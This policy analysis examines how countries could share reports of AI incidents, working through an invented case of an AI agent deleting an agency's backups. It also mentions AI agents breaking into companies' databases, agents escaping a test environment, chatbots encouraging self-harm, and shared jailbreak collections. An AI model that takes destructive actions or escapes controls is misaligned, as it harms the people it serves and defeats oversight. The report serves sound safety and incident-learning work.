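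People choose what goes into the AI Incident Database, and their interests affect the totals. According to Mengesha and colleagues, 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. Atherton says the database gained a cluster of entries from Kosovo because he searched the local press there for older cases. He warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

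A single entry can also represent one person or thousands. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the database for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The search found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Some of the 12 described a pattern across many users, so the model's estimate of the number of cases they represented ranged from 10,014 to 110,025.

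Participants in the pilot would do well to collect rough figures on how much AI agents are used, because even a reliable count of incidents would not show on its own whether a technology was becoming more dangerous. American regulators require companies to report certain crashes of self-driving vehicles, and Mengesha and colleagues found that relevant reports rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that the distance these vehicles drove rose from about 57 million miles to 187 million, so reports per million miles fell by about 40%. Reports about AI agents could likewise double in a year when their use tripled.

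Most failures never reach a news-based database. Mengesha and colleagues describe six hurdles. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and disclose it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. Losses at each stage multiply, so if half of all events cleared each hurdle (an invented figure), only one in 64 would appear. Dramatic events with English-speaking victims get through most easily, while slow or scattered harm tends to be missed.

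Near misses inside organisations are especially hard for outsiders to learn about. Nobody outside the invented agency noticed the deleted backups, so no journalist could have written about them. The case of Yue's emails became public, but a clerk in a records office is much less likely to make the news. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), which sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, therefore describes changes in media coverage and does not survey what goes wrong at work.

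Some evidence from inside companies supports Wong's interest in users. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of failures in cloud services that provide generative AI, which found that people, not automatic monitors, had reported 38.3% of them. Those were failures of the services themselves, so the figure may not apply to an agent that deletes the wrong files. But an automatic monitor would be even less likely to detect that mistake, since the agent had permission to give every command it gave.

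### Do two people classify the same event alike?

Shared categories help only if officials in different countries apply them the same way. Researchers often measure this with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two people agree completely and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Suppose two officials sort 100 reports into two equally common categories. By chance they would agree on about 50. If they agree on 78, that is 28 of the 50 possible agreements beyond chance, so kappa is 0.56.

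Mengesha and colleagues found the same average agreement among three people who judged whether database entries matched a question about injuries and damage involving self-driving vehicles. Agreement was higher, at 0.68, among four people who judged entries on chatbots and self-harm. Both groups agreed more on what had happened than on whether the entry concerned the right kind of system or user. A language model agreed with the human raters about as well as they agreed with one another. The researchers call this only a rough check because it involved few raters and a single run of one model.

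Causes seem harder to classify than harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 AI incidents involving children and tests how well coders agreed on a random sample of 150. Before the coders discussed their differences, their agreement was acceptable on the type of harm but only moderate on how the system had failed. One likely reason is that public sources often leave the cause uncertain. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022), experts applied the Goals, Methods, and Failures scheme to 41 incidents from public sources. They could mark only about half of their labels as known, and marked the rest as "potential".

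Harm can also be hard to label. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) proposes a scheme for labelling AI security incidents, which three of its designers tested by each labelling the same five events. On average, 71% of all the labels they used were shared. They disagreed most about harm, an area in which two of them had much less experience than the third. Five events are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that officials would need written guidance and some practice.

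Much higher agreement is possible when the task is narrow. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted 156 failures of a service that runs AI models into four causes: infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and operations. Two people first tested a draft rulebook on about a fifth of the cases and settled their disagreements. When the researchers later had 31 cases labelled again, kappa was 0.89. The engineers had a short list of causes and a tested rulebook, and all the failures came from a single kind of service. Officials would have a harder job comparing a school's chatbot with a bank's AI agent.

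None of these studies set out to test whether governments would agree. Participants could find out with little effort by asking officials in each country to classify the same 50 invented reports and comparing the results. If agreement on causes was poor, they could drop causes from the shared categories and leave them to later investigation. This would also make the categories quicker to apply than the larger schemes, which few people have had time to use. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that 214 incidents had been classified under the CSET scheme and 188 under Goals, Methods, and Failures. Two years later, neither scheme covered the whole database.

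### What a report on an AI agent needs

An AI agent takes many steps, often in several programs, and a harmful step may result from something it misread much earlier. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) look for causes in three places: the system, including how the developer trained it; the context, such as the tools it could use; and errors in how it understood or carried out the task. All three could have contributed to the deletion of the backups. Training might have taught the model that identical files are redundant, the agency gave it the power to delete files, and it misread what the employee meant by files that nobody needs.

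To tell these explanations apart, an investigator needs facts that most general forms have no dedicated field for. One is the exact version of the model, since a supplier may replace the model inside a product without changing the product's name. Another is the full set of instructions the agent received, which includes the employee's request and, usually, standing instructions that the supplier adds and its customers never see. A standing instruction to free up storage space could explain the deletions better than anything the employee typed.

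The report should also list the agent's tools and permissions, including whether it needed approval before it deleted anything. This may be the most useful part for other organisations, because they can check their own settings the same day. Permissions often change after an incident, so the agency should copy the old settings before it corrects them.

An activity log shows what the agent did and in what order. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that organisations record an AI system's inputs and outputs, the model version and any changes to which tools it can use, in a form that would reveal tampering. Organisations have to set up this logging before anything goes wrong. Ezell and colleagues call for standards on what to log and for incentives or requirements to cooperate with investigations. They also warn that uncertainty about legal liability may discourage organisations from documenting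 incidents.

In a near miss, it matters who or what prevented the harm. If the software had asked for confirmation and an employee had refused, a safeguard would have worked. Instead, the clerk happened to notice that the backup store was shrinking, and other agencies can't rely on that kind of luck. The OECD's form has an optional field for actions taken, but no separate field for the person or safeguard that intervened.

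A template that Sidhu and colleagues published in July 2026 has the same gap. Its list of intended uses includes facial recognition and conversational AI but not AI agents, and its list of harms has no option for harm that did not occur, though a reporter can write in "other" for both. Unlike the OECD's form, it separates initial, follow-up and final reports, links them with a shared number, and lets people mark some answers as known, estimated or unknown. Agencies are more likely to report early if they can say which facts they don't know.

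### A sample report on the deleted backups

The sample report below includes the OECD's seven mandatory items (marked with asterisks), some of its optional items, and the additional facts about agents. The case is invented, as are the times and other small details.

| Field | What the agency could write | Could it answer alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Title* | AI agent deleted backups while tidying records | Yes |
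| Description* | An employee told the agent to merge duplicate entries and remove files that nobody needed. It began deleting backups. | Yes |
| AI system's link to the event* | Direct cause; human error (access too broad) | Provisionally |
| Person reporting* | Records manager at a public agency that uses the system | Yes |
| Supporting material* | Agent's command log; log from the backup store | Partly |
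| Severity* | Serious hazard | Yes, but others might choose differently |
| Type of harm* | Property and public interest; potential, apart from some lost copies | Yes |
| Date and time | 3 November; began 10:42, noticed 10:51, stopped 10:53 | Yes |
| Product and model version | Product known; exact model version unknown | No |
| User's instruction | The employee's full request, copied word for word | Yes |
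| Standing instructions | Unknown | No |
| Tools and permissions | Could read, change and delete files in the records and backup stores; needed no approval | Yes |
| Level of autonomy | High; nobody had the task of watching it | Yes |
| Activity log | Every command, with times; no record of how the model chose them | Partly |
| Who intervened | A clerk, by chance; no alarm sounded | Yes |
| Cause | Unknown; the agent seems to have treated identical copies as duplicates | No |
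| Steps to reproduce | Not yet attempted | Partly |
| Similar cases elsewhere | Unknown | No |
| Action taken | Removed the agent's access to backups; made new copies | Yes |

The agency could complete all seven mandatory items at least partly and still leave out much of what an investigator would want. It would need the developer, or the company that supplied the agent, to identify the model version and disclose the standing instructions. The developer could also run the same task on several versions of the model to see whether the fault was new, and search for complaints from other customers. The agency could try to reproduce the event on a copy of its files, but if the agent behaved properly the second time, the agency would not know whether the developer had changed something in between.

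Countries are most likely to differ on severity. The agency chose "serious hazard" because years of public records were at risk. An official who thought a disk failure that week was unlikely might choose "hazard", and one who counted the lost copies as harm might choose "incident". The form should therefore include the facts behind the choice, such as how many copies survived and whether the live records were intact.

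Getting the missing answers may be slow. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers and found that only six explicitly described channels for reporting problems. The others may have channels that their frameworks do not mention, but having a channel does not oblige a company to answer questions about how its model works.

The agency should send its report without waiting for the developer's answers, because another office could use the entries on instructions and permissions to remove its own agent's access to backups that afternoon. When the developer replied, the agency could add the model version and the likely cause in a follow-up under the same number. Without that reply, an office that had already upgraded to a newer model could not know whether the fault was still there.

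## How could reports be exchanged safely, and why would anyone send them?

A small pilot would probably work best if a body in each country collected full reports and sent the other countries copies without names, with quick alerts for anything urgent. Nuclear regulators have exchanged reports through national coordinators since the 1980s, and the countries taking part include several bitter rivals. Persuading organisations to report at all may be harder than exchanging the reports securely. An agency that reports its own near miss takes on work and some legal risk, while others get most of the benefit.

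### How much would a pool of reports pick up?

Suppose 50 organisations run similar AI agents, and each has a 2% chance per year of experiencing a particular failure, such as an agent deleting backups. One organisation would expect to see this failure about once in 50 years, but the chance that at least one of the 50 sees it in a given year is about 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

If organisations report only one case in five, each one's yearly chance of both meeting the failure and reporting it falls to 0.4%. The chance that a pool of 50 organisations receives at least one report in a year is then about 18% (1 − 0.996^50). Getting back to roughly 64% at the same reporting rate would take about 250 organisations.

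A single report may not be enough either, because an official could attribute it to one agency's unusual settings. The chance of two or more reports in a year would be about 26% if organisations reported every case, but less than 2% if they reported one in five.

These figures assume that failures are independent, so a failure at one organisation makes a failure at another no more or less likely. That is often wrong for AI. If 50 customers run the same model and the developer releases a faulty update, they may all have trouble in the same week. If they always failed together, the yearly chance of any failure would be 2%, not 64%, but the pool would almost certainly receive a report because 50 organisations could each send one. The calculation also assumes that each decision to report is independent. If one supplier's contract discourages all its customers from reporting, the pool could receive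 no reports even of a failure that hit every one of them.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Improving the International System for Operating Experience Feedback* (2008) argues that pooling reports is particularly valuable to countries with only a few nuclear facilities. Pooling AI incident reports would be similarly valuable to a small country like Singapore. The IAEA report adds that smaller warning events nearly always precede a serious accident at a nuclear power plant. Nobody has shown that this is also true of serious AI accidents.

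The same arithmetic applies to leaks. If 50 offices receive a sensitive report and each has a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is again about 64%.

### What a leak can cost

In October 2026, news of two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, spread before the fixes were out. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers had found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but the bugs stayed unfixed because they seemed impossible to exploit. In 2026, a team at the security firm Calif found a way to exploit them, with some help from AI.

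According to Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, the confidential report dates from 27 August and the developers finished the fix on 18 October. Those who knew had agreed to wait until Thursday 22 October. On Tuesday 20 October, an anonymous post, a screenshot of an attack tool and a short video appeared online. The post and the video soon came down, but copies of the post had already spread. A security company then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real, and PHP brought its release forward by a day.

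For that day, people who ran websites had heard an alarming rumour but had no fix. Government agencies urged organisations to take their sites offline until they could repair them, according to *Critical PHP vulnerabilities expose vast majority of websites to potential compromise* (Geller, 2026). Some owners shut their sites down as a precaution, according to *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (TechTarget, 2026).

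Much of the advice circulating was also wrong. The most common tip, switching off a setting, helped against only one of the two flaws. PHP's official notice listed a different temporary measure first for the flaw that let attackers run their own code on a server without logging in. Daubois did not find that measure in any of the write-ups he read.

The leak seems to have caused more confusion and lost service than break-ins. Whittaker concludes that website owners largely escaped mass hacking. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempted attacks came on 17 October, three days before the public leak, and that mass activity began shortly after the fixes came out. Keeping the secret until Thursday would not have prevented those first attempts. In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) was still asking in December whether the reaction had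 been excessive.

Secrecy also had a drawback. Ferreira (2026) reported in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that a small team of maintainers had known of the bug for two years. If more people had known, one of them might have seen how dangerous it was and got it fixed in 2024, though one might equally have sold it.

Many AI reports would be less dangerous than this. A report that an agent once mistook backups for duplicates is of limited use to a criminal who has no access to such an agent. But if a report quoted a sentence that made the agent delete files when hidden in an email, anyone who read it could use it until the developer fixed the fault. The pilot's participants could send reports of that kind first to whoever can fix the fault, and share reports of ordinary mistakes more freely. They could also agree in advance who would publish correct advice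 if a report leaked early, since in the PHP case rumours spread for a day before correct advice appeared.

### Three designs for the exchange

Participants could send every report to one central body, have national bodies exchange de-identified reports, or share only summaries and alerts.

| Design | Who sees what | What can leak | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One central body | Its staff see full reports from every country; participants see what the staff send back | Every country's reports at once, with names | Reports that governments or companies won't send abroad |
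| National bodies exchanging de-identified reports | Each body sees full reports from its own country and nameless ones from the others | One country's full reports; details from which a reader could guess a name | Some context, and easy follow-up questions |
| Summaries and alerts only | Whoever collected the report keeps it; the others see a short warning | Little, though a warning can point attackers to a weakness | The evidence behind the warning, and most patterns across countries |

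A central body would be best at spotting patterns. Its analysts could notice that a bank in Kenya and a school in Finland had the same fault, and could phone both. But anyone who broke into its files would get a list of weaknesses in every participating country. In July, AI agents showed how quickly they could get into a company's databases. Governments would probably withhold their most useful reports because of this risk.

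In the nuclear industry, each country filters its reports before they enter a shared database. The International Reporting System for Operating Experience, which the IAEA runs with the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, began in 1980 as a trial among OECD countries, much as Wong's pilot would. In 1983 the IAEA opened it to all its members with nuclear power programmes. By 2022 it had 37 participating countries, according to the IAEA's *Incident Reporting Systems for Nuclear Installations*.

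The common system's members include Russia and Ukraine, India and Pakistan, and the United States, China and Iran. Political hostility has evidently not prevented such a system, though membership does not show how candid each country is.

NEA and IAEA's *Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experiences from the IAEA/NEA Incident Reporting System 2015-2017* (2020) describes a system in which each country appoints a coordinator, who decides which events are of international interest. The coordinator can send a short preliminary report within a month if the matter is urgent, and then a main report with causes and lessons. Users receive passwords according to what they need to know, and the public has no access. The two agencies argue that this restriction encourages openness.

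Britain's coordinators work at its nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, which sets out their duties in *The Role of the UK National Coordinators* (2021). They search the regulator's own incident database for events from which others could learn something new, and meet regularly with plant operators to identify more. The operators have written most of the reports, because they know most about what happened. The coordinators also control which British users can see the database, and they try to keep reports general enough to avoid export-controlled technical details.

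The OECD's *Operation of a Nuclear Power Plant Incident Reporting System* sets out the system's original rules on onward sharing. A report normally carried the label "Restricted", which let the receiving authority pass it on within its own country for official purposes. If the reporting country asked for "Confidential" instead, only listed recipients got the report, and they needed that country's permission to pass it on. Anyone could ask a question through the NEA's secretariat, which sent the answer to all participants. An AI pilot could copy this last rule to recover some of the information lost through de-identification.

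Nuclear reports name the plant, unlike the reports that national AI bodies might exchange. Experts need to know the plant's exact design, and there are so few plants that hiding the name would rarely work. Far more organisations use AI, so removing their names could protect them, but that alone would not be enough. The sample report on the deleted backups gives the date and the times to the minute. In a small country, a reader who knew which agencies had bought that product might work out which one was involved. The national body could give the month instead of the day and write "public body" instead of "land registry".

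De-identification also makes it harder to count events. If an international bank reported one failure in both Singapore and Germany, recipients might count it as two. The national bodies could avoid this by giving each event a reference number that only they could trace.

The nuclear system handles few reports. Countries sent 231 in 1985 and 77 in 2018, and the recent average of about 80 a year is little more than two per country. NEA and IAEA warn that, as in aviation, the number of reports does not measure safety. A pilot with ten countries reporting at the same rate would receive about 23 reports a year. A handful of analysts could read each one carefully, but so few reports would be unlikely to reveal a rare fault.

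Sharing a lesson does not ensure that anyone applies it. NEA and IAEA found that events similar to earlier ones kept appearing, and concluded that plants had not always carried out the corrections properly.

The IAEA's safety guide *Operating Experience Feedback for Nuclear Installations* leaves out experience relating to security, mainly because some of it may be confidential. Separating safety from security would be hard for AI, because a report on an innocent mistake, such as the deleted backups, could also help an extortionist.

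**Cyber response teams.** Teams that help organisations deal with cyberattacks have long exchanged warnings under rules about onward sharing. Many use the Traffic Light Protocol, which their international association, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, maintains. The sender marks each message with one of four labels:

- red, for the individual recipients only;
- amber, for people who need to know in the recipient's organisation and among its clients (a stricter version excludes the clients);
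- green, for the wider security community but not the public;
- clear, for anyone.

A recipient who wants to share a message more widely has to ask the sender. The protocol is a convention without legal force of its own, so it depends largely on trust and on each team's wish to keep receiving warnings. Participants could split one event into several messages with different labels. The name of the agency whose backups were deleted could be marked red, its settings amber, and the advice not to let agents delete backups clear.

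Alerts containing only that advice would spread news quickly, but they would be a poor way to investigate a cause because they would leave out the reasons for the advice. An office told only to "check your agents' permissions" could not tell whether removing the power to delete files was enough, or whether the agent might also overwrite them. The PHP case shows how readily people adopt the wrong remedy when they have a warning but not the facts behind it.

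Frontier developers already exchange some safety information with each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, got its member companies to sign a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six participants: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Forum members may share information on weaknesses in models, threats such as attempts to access them without authorisation, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use it only for nine listed purposes, all concerned with safety or security, such as testing models and improving safeguards. This should prevent a company from using a rival's weakness in its sales pitch. The Forum also protects intellectual property and checks compliance with competition law, which can restrict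 what rival companies tell each other.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members had shared information about security flaws, along with collections of jailbreaks, which are inputs that bypass a model's safeguards. The Forum credits the exchange with concrete improvements but gives no figures. The full information-sharing agreement is not public, as a comment in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how the Forum enforces it.

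OpenAI and Anthropic were both members of the Forum in July 2026, yet Anthropic seems to have searched its test records because of OpenAI's public statement, not a private warning through the Forum. User organisations are not part of the agreement. A national body could still pass a report about a faulty model to the model's developer, which could then warn the other developers through the Forum. The Forum intends to include more developers and to explore sharing with governments.

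National exchange suits a pilot better than a central body does because governments could begin without first agreeing on a host, and a break-in would expose only one country's full reports. Its main weakness is that every participating country needs a body that its own agencies and businesses trust. A country without one would have to choose between its AI regulator, if it has one, and its cyber response team, which may be good at handling attacks but have little experience with mistakes an AI agent makes when nobody has attacked it.

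### Why organisations stay silent, and what might change that

Legal risk is an obvious reason not to report an incident. In the sample report, the agency whose backups were deleted admits that it gave its AI agent too much access. If the records had belonged to a company that later sued, its lawyer could use that admission against the agency. The Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing information soon loses its value if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage.

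A law could prevent courts and regulators from using the report itself while leaving them free to establish the facts in other ways. Otherwise, an organisation could stop evidence from being used against it by reporting it. Aviation has a limited version of this protection, and in 2015 the US Congress protected companies from lawsuits over sharing cybersecurity threat data under set conditions. Despite this protection, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found in 2024 that use of the government's automated sharing service had fallen sharply since 2020.

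Reports also have less protection when they are shared across borders. Singapore could promise an agency that no Singaporean court would use its report, but that promise would not bind a Canadian court or a Canadian official answering a freedom of information request. Until participants had matching laws, each would be wise to send abroad only information it was willing to see published.

Developers also have reason to be cautious because, if a user organisation told them about a serious incident, they might have to report it under EU law. The Forum argues that sharing schemes should not accidentally trigger reporting duties, because companies would share less if they did. This is a fair point about near misses, but an exemption for events that caused serious harm would be a mistake, since a developer could avoid its duty to report them by taking part in the pilot.

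A public agency is likely to worry more about its reputation than about lawsuits. Confidential reporting, as in NASA's system, would work better than anonymous reporting, because the national body could still ask the agency what the agent had permission to do before removing the agency's name.

Contracts can stop even a willing organisation from reporting an incident. A supplier's terms may treat an agent's standing instructions, logs or test results as confidential, and a cautious lawyer would advise the customer not to share them. Governments are large customers, so without new legislation they could insist that every AI contract they sign let the buyer send incident reports to the national body and require the supplier to answer that body's questions. Private businesses with less bargaining power might need the law to override confidentiality terms.

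Reporting also takes effort. The agency's sample report has 19 fields, and someone would have to fill them in on top of their usual work, for an event that ended well. A national body could accept a few lines or a phone call and write the rest itself. Britain's nuclear coordinators reduce the burden on operators by helping to choose the few events worth a full report.

People are more likely to report incidents if they get something useful back. The nuclear system emails its users when a new report appears, and Kataoka's *Operating Experience Feedback Activities in International Organizations* describes how Japan's regulator uses lessons from the system in its inspections. The agency would benefit most from learning that three others had seen the same fault, and which setting stopped it.

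Participants could also limit access to those who contribute reports, so that nobody could read about others' failures while hiding their own. But an organisation with no failures would have nothing to contribute, and a strict quota would encourage trivial reports. The original nuclear rules handled this by letting a country without a nuclear plant receive reports as an observer if it agreed to report its own incidents should it ever have a reactor. An AI pilot could likewise ask for a commitment to report, and remove members who clearly broke it.

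### Should reporting be voluntary or compulsory?

Critics of voluntary reporting argue that it misses the worst cases, because organisations with the most to hide are the least likely to come forward. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department found that hospitals' reporting systems, which depend on staff choosing to make reports, had captured only 14% of the harm identified in a review of Medicare patients. The calculation above assumes a higher share, one case in five.

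However, hospital staff left harmful events unreported mainly because they had not recognised them as something to report, rather than to conceal them. These unrecognised events made up 61% of all harmful events. Another 25% also went unreported, although staff usually reported events of that kind. A legal duty to report might have helped with the second group, but the first needed clearer definitions and training.

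A legal duty does not guarantee honesty either. In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million of Uber's customers and drivers, and the company hid this for a year even though American states already required businesses to disclose such breaches. But the duty gave the states grounds to act once the theft came out, and Uber paid them $148 million. A purely voluntary scheme provides no such grounds for acting against an organisation that decides not to report.

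Defenders of voluntary reporting reply that mandatory reporting produces thin, defensive reports. The Frontier Model Forum argues that broad or vague requirements generate so many reports that the serious ones get lost, and that deadlines requiring full findings before an investigation is finished lead to premature, unreliable reports. The Forum is not neutral, since its members would have to meet these requirements, but regulators have encountered the same problem.

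In 2018 EU law began to require organisations to report many breaches of personal data within 72 hours. That September James Dipple-Johnstone, a deputy head of Britain's data protection regulator, said the regulator was getting about 500 calls a week on its breach line, and roughly a third concerned cases that did not need reporting. He said some organisations were reporting too much to manage what they saw as their own risk, and some reports were incomplete.

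Denmark's experience with air traffic controllers suggests that mandatory reporting can work if the people reporting are protected. In 2001 Denmark required controllers to report incidents, but made the reports confidential and largely free of punishment. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, which makes it hard to argue that compulsion always discourages reporting. However, the duty and the protection were introduced together, so the increase doesn't show which mattered more, and the number of reports doesn't measure their quality.

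The nuclear exchange is also less voluntary than it looks. Countries choose which events to send, but the Convention on Nuclear Safety obliges its members to have programmes for collecting operating experience and to share what is important. In Britain, operators must have arrangements for reporting incidents as a condition of their licences. The coordinators therefore have a steady supply of reports to choose from. Wong's pilot would have no such supply of AI near misses in most countries, because existing laws rarely require anyone to report them.

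The two sides are closer on serious harm than on near misses. The Forum accepts a role for formal reports of serious incidents if the law defines them precisely, but wants to leave most near misses to voluntary channels. Dixon and Frase's proposal for mandatory reporting would include near misses. That requirement would be hard to enforce because a near miss often leaves no victim to complain and no damage for an inspector to find. If the agency with the deleted backups said nothing, the authorities would probably never know.

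Voluntary reporting is therefore a sensible starting point for near misses, but it is a poor substitute for a legal duty when someone has died or lost a great deal. For those cases, the pilot would do better to use reports that organisations already have to make, where the law allows governments to share them. Developers' goodwill may fill part of the gap, though it does not bind them. CNA's *Singapore asks major tech firms for full transparency* (2026) reports that large technology companies generally showed "an attitude of cooperation" when Singapore asked them for full transparency and faster sharing.

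The participants could also measure how much goes unreported under a voluntary scheme. A few organisations could search their agents' logs for a month, interview the staff who worked with them, and compare the findings with what staff had reported. If they found ten near misses and staff had reported two of them, the participants would have a rough first estimate of the reporting rate, and would know not to assume that a year with few reports had few incidents.

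## Who has agreed to share incident reports so far?

By early December 2026, no country, company or international body appears to have publicly joined Wong's pilot or offered to host it. The nearest thing to an agreement is the Paris Declaration of 9 November, in which a group of governments and AI companies endorsed sharing information about serious incidents. They did not set up a system for sharing it, and Singapore was not among the first signatories.

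### After the October meeting

In a joint statement after the leaders' meeting of 28 October, Finland and Norway promised an expert-level process among interested countries to consider ways to improve AI safety and security, EconoTimes reports. That process could include the pilot, since experts would have to draft its incident categories, but it could equally focus on testing standards. Neither government seems to have announced a first session or named the countries taking part.

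Norway will chair digital cooperation among the Nordic and Baltic countries in 2027. On 6 November its digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, said that the safety of the most advanced models would be Norway's main priority as chair. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026), Norway will use the year to follow up the September Call, which asked for shared reporting of serious incidents.

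The Nordic and Baltic countries have much the same reason as Singapore to want reports from users. At the meeting where Micaelsen spoke, their ministers declared that the region had become too reliant on a few providers of critical digital services. Teo had given a similar warning in May, that countries may come to rely on AI systems they "do not control and cannot fully inspect". But Wong wanted groups that span regions, so the Nordic and Baltic countries would need partners from elsewhere. There is no report that Micaelsen mentioned the pilot.

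### What the signatories agreed in Paris

President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the Paris meeting 12 days after Wong made his proposal. About 50 people took part in person or by video, including heads of government, researchers, and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. Macron's office published the resulting *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). Its signatories listed earlier efforts it built on, including the September Call and a UN Security Council meeting on AI, but did not mention Wong's pilot.

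The third of the declaration's three main commitments concerns incidents. In the version published by the Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories commit themselves to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems. The details are weaker. The signatories call rapid alert systems "essential" and want to build them on existing arrangements for responding to incidents, including cyberattacks. They also "recognize the value" of strengthening existing reporting arrangements, so that participants classify incidents the same way and share information in time, and of considering whether a mechanism for cooperation would be useful and how much it should cover.

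A government could act on that last point by holding one meeting and concluding that no mechanism was needed. The text does not require anyone to send a report.

The signatories agreed to share information about serious cyber incidents, serious "AI control incidents" and "other material precursor signals of serious harm", but they define none of these terms. The July intrusions would probably count as both cyber and control incidents, since AI agents broke into other organisations' systems and OpenAI's agents had first escaped a test environment.

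The deleted backups are harder to classify. The agent had permission to delete files, so this was not a cyberattack, and the agent stopped as soon as the clerk cut off its access, so it hardly escaped control. The deletion might be a precursor signal. One deletion in one office would probably not be "material", but the same deletion in a dozen agencies would be, so someone would have to collect the agencies' reports to know whether they mattered.

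The firmest promise in this part of the declaration is to whistleblowers. Policy makers "commit to offer" employees and others secure and confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic risks without retaliation. An engineer who knew that a developer had concealed an escape from a test environment could use such a channel, but the clerk probably could not, because the near loss of one agency's records is not a systemic risk.

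The signatories also made more definite commitments on testing than on incidents. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing methods and results. They did not promise a common format for incident reports.

### How the declaration compares with Wong's pilot

| Point | Wong's pilot | Paris Declaration |
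|---|---|---|
| Status | One government's proposal | Political statement by governments and companies |
| Who would share | Interested countries and parties; companies' role unclear | Companies with governments, governments with one another, AI companies with one another |
| User organisations | A main source of reports | Not named as a source |
| Events covered | Serious failures and near misses, including those that no rule requires anyone to report | Serious cyber and AI control incidents, and material warning signs |
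| Categories | Agree on a common set as the first step | Align classification; no order of work |
| Contents of a report | To be agreed along with the categories | Not specified |
| Speed | Not specified | Timely sharing and rapid alerts |
| Means of exchange | Explore secure ways to collect and exchange reports | Build on existing arrangements; explore whether a mechanism would help |
| Confidentiality | Respect legitimate security and commercial sensitivities | Confidential channels for whistleblowers; no terms for incident reports |
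| Next step | Run a trial, then consider a wider framework | No date or trial |

Wong's proposal and the Paris declaration overlap most on categories and differ most in how they treat users. Wong started from what businesses and governments see when they use AI. In Paris, policy makers, researchers and developers made the commitment on incidents. The declaration's introduction describes businesses, institutions and citizens as groups to protect.

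No bank or hospital signed, and the text contains no invitation for them to report, but a broad reading could include users of AI. The signatories wrote of sharing "between companies and government", and specified "AI companies" only for sharing among companies. A bank that reported a failed AI agent to its regulator would fit the wider wording. A public agency is part of a government, so its reports could enter an exchange between governments if someone in its own country collected them.

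Wong's proposal left the role of developers unclear, and the declaration is stronger on this point. The agency in the invented case would need the developer or supplier to fill the gaps in its report. Developers that signed in Paris committed to disclose the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their models. If a signatory already knew that its model tended to mistake backups for duplicates, the agency could cite that commitment when asking why the developer had not warned it, but could not enforce it in court.

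The two efforts could therefore complement each other, with users reporting what happened and developers explaining why. But if the expert talks that Finland and Norway announced produced one set of incident categories and the Paris signatories produced another, officials would have to translate between them, which common categories are meant to avoid. Finland and Norway signed the declaration, so their officials could prevent this by taking the same draft to both groups.

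### Who signed, and when

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), posted on 9 November, lists six signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Government of the Netherlands published a list of nine the next day, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It dates all nine signatures 9 November, so the difference may reflect slow paperwork rather than later decisions to sign.

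The number of companies, by contrast, fell. Canada's list has ten: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The Dutch list leaves out Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, without explanation. Canada also named four civil society signatories, including LawZero, the AI safety organisation of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) still reported six countries and ten companies on the evening of 10 November.

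The text also varied slightly. Canada's version lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as the areas that urgently need results. The French and Dutch versions add verification, which means checking whether others have kept their promises. Agreeing to this is harder than agreeing to tell others about a failure.

Singapore is on neither list, but this is weak evidence that it disagrees with the declaration. Both lists are from the first two days, and the Prime Minister of Canada's office described the declaration as open to new endorsements, so the number of signatories may have grown since 10 November. Singapore had already signed a similar demand in September, and the declaration's aims on incident classification are close to Wong's first step.

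The September and November lists together show more interested governments than either does alone. Britain, France and Japan had not signed the September Call as of 22 September, but they signed in Paris. Canada, Finland and Norway signed both texts. Germany, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore signed in September but are missing from the early Paris lists. Signing either text does not amount to joining the pilot, and a government that favours sharing serious incidents in principle may still hesitate to describe its own agencies' mistakes to foreigners.

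OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face signed the Paris commitments. All three were involved in July's intrusions. Stanciuc reports that Google and Meta did not sign, and Amazon is not named in either group. Google, Meta and Amazon are half of the six companies in the Frontier Model Forum's private sharing agreement. A public body that used a Google model could not rely on the Paris commitments when asking Google for an explanation, although Google might well answer anyway.

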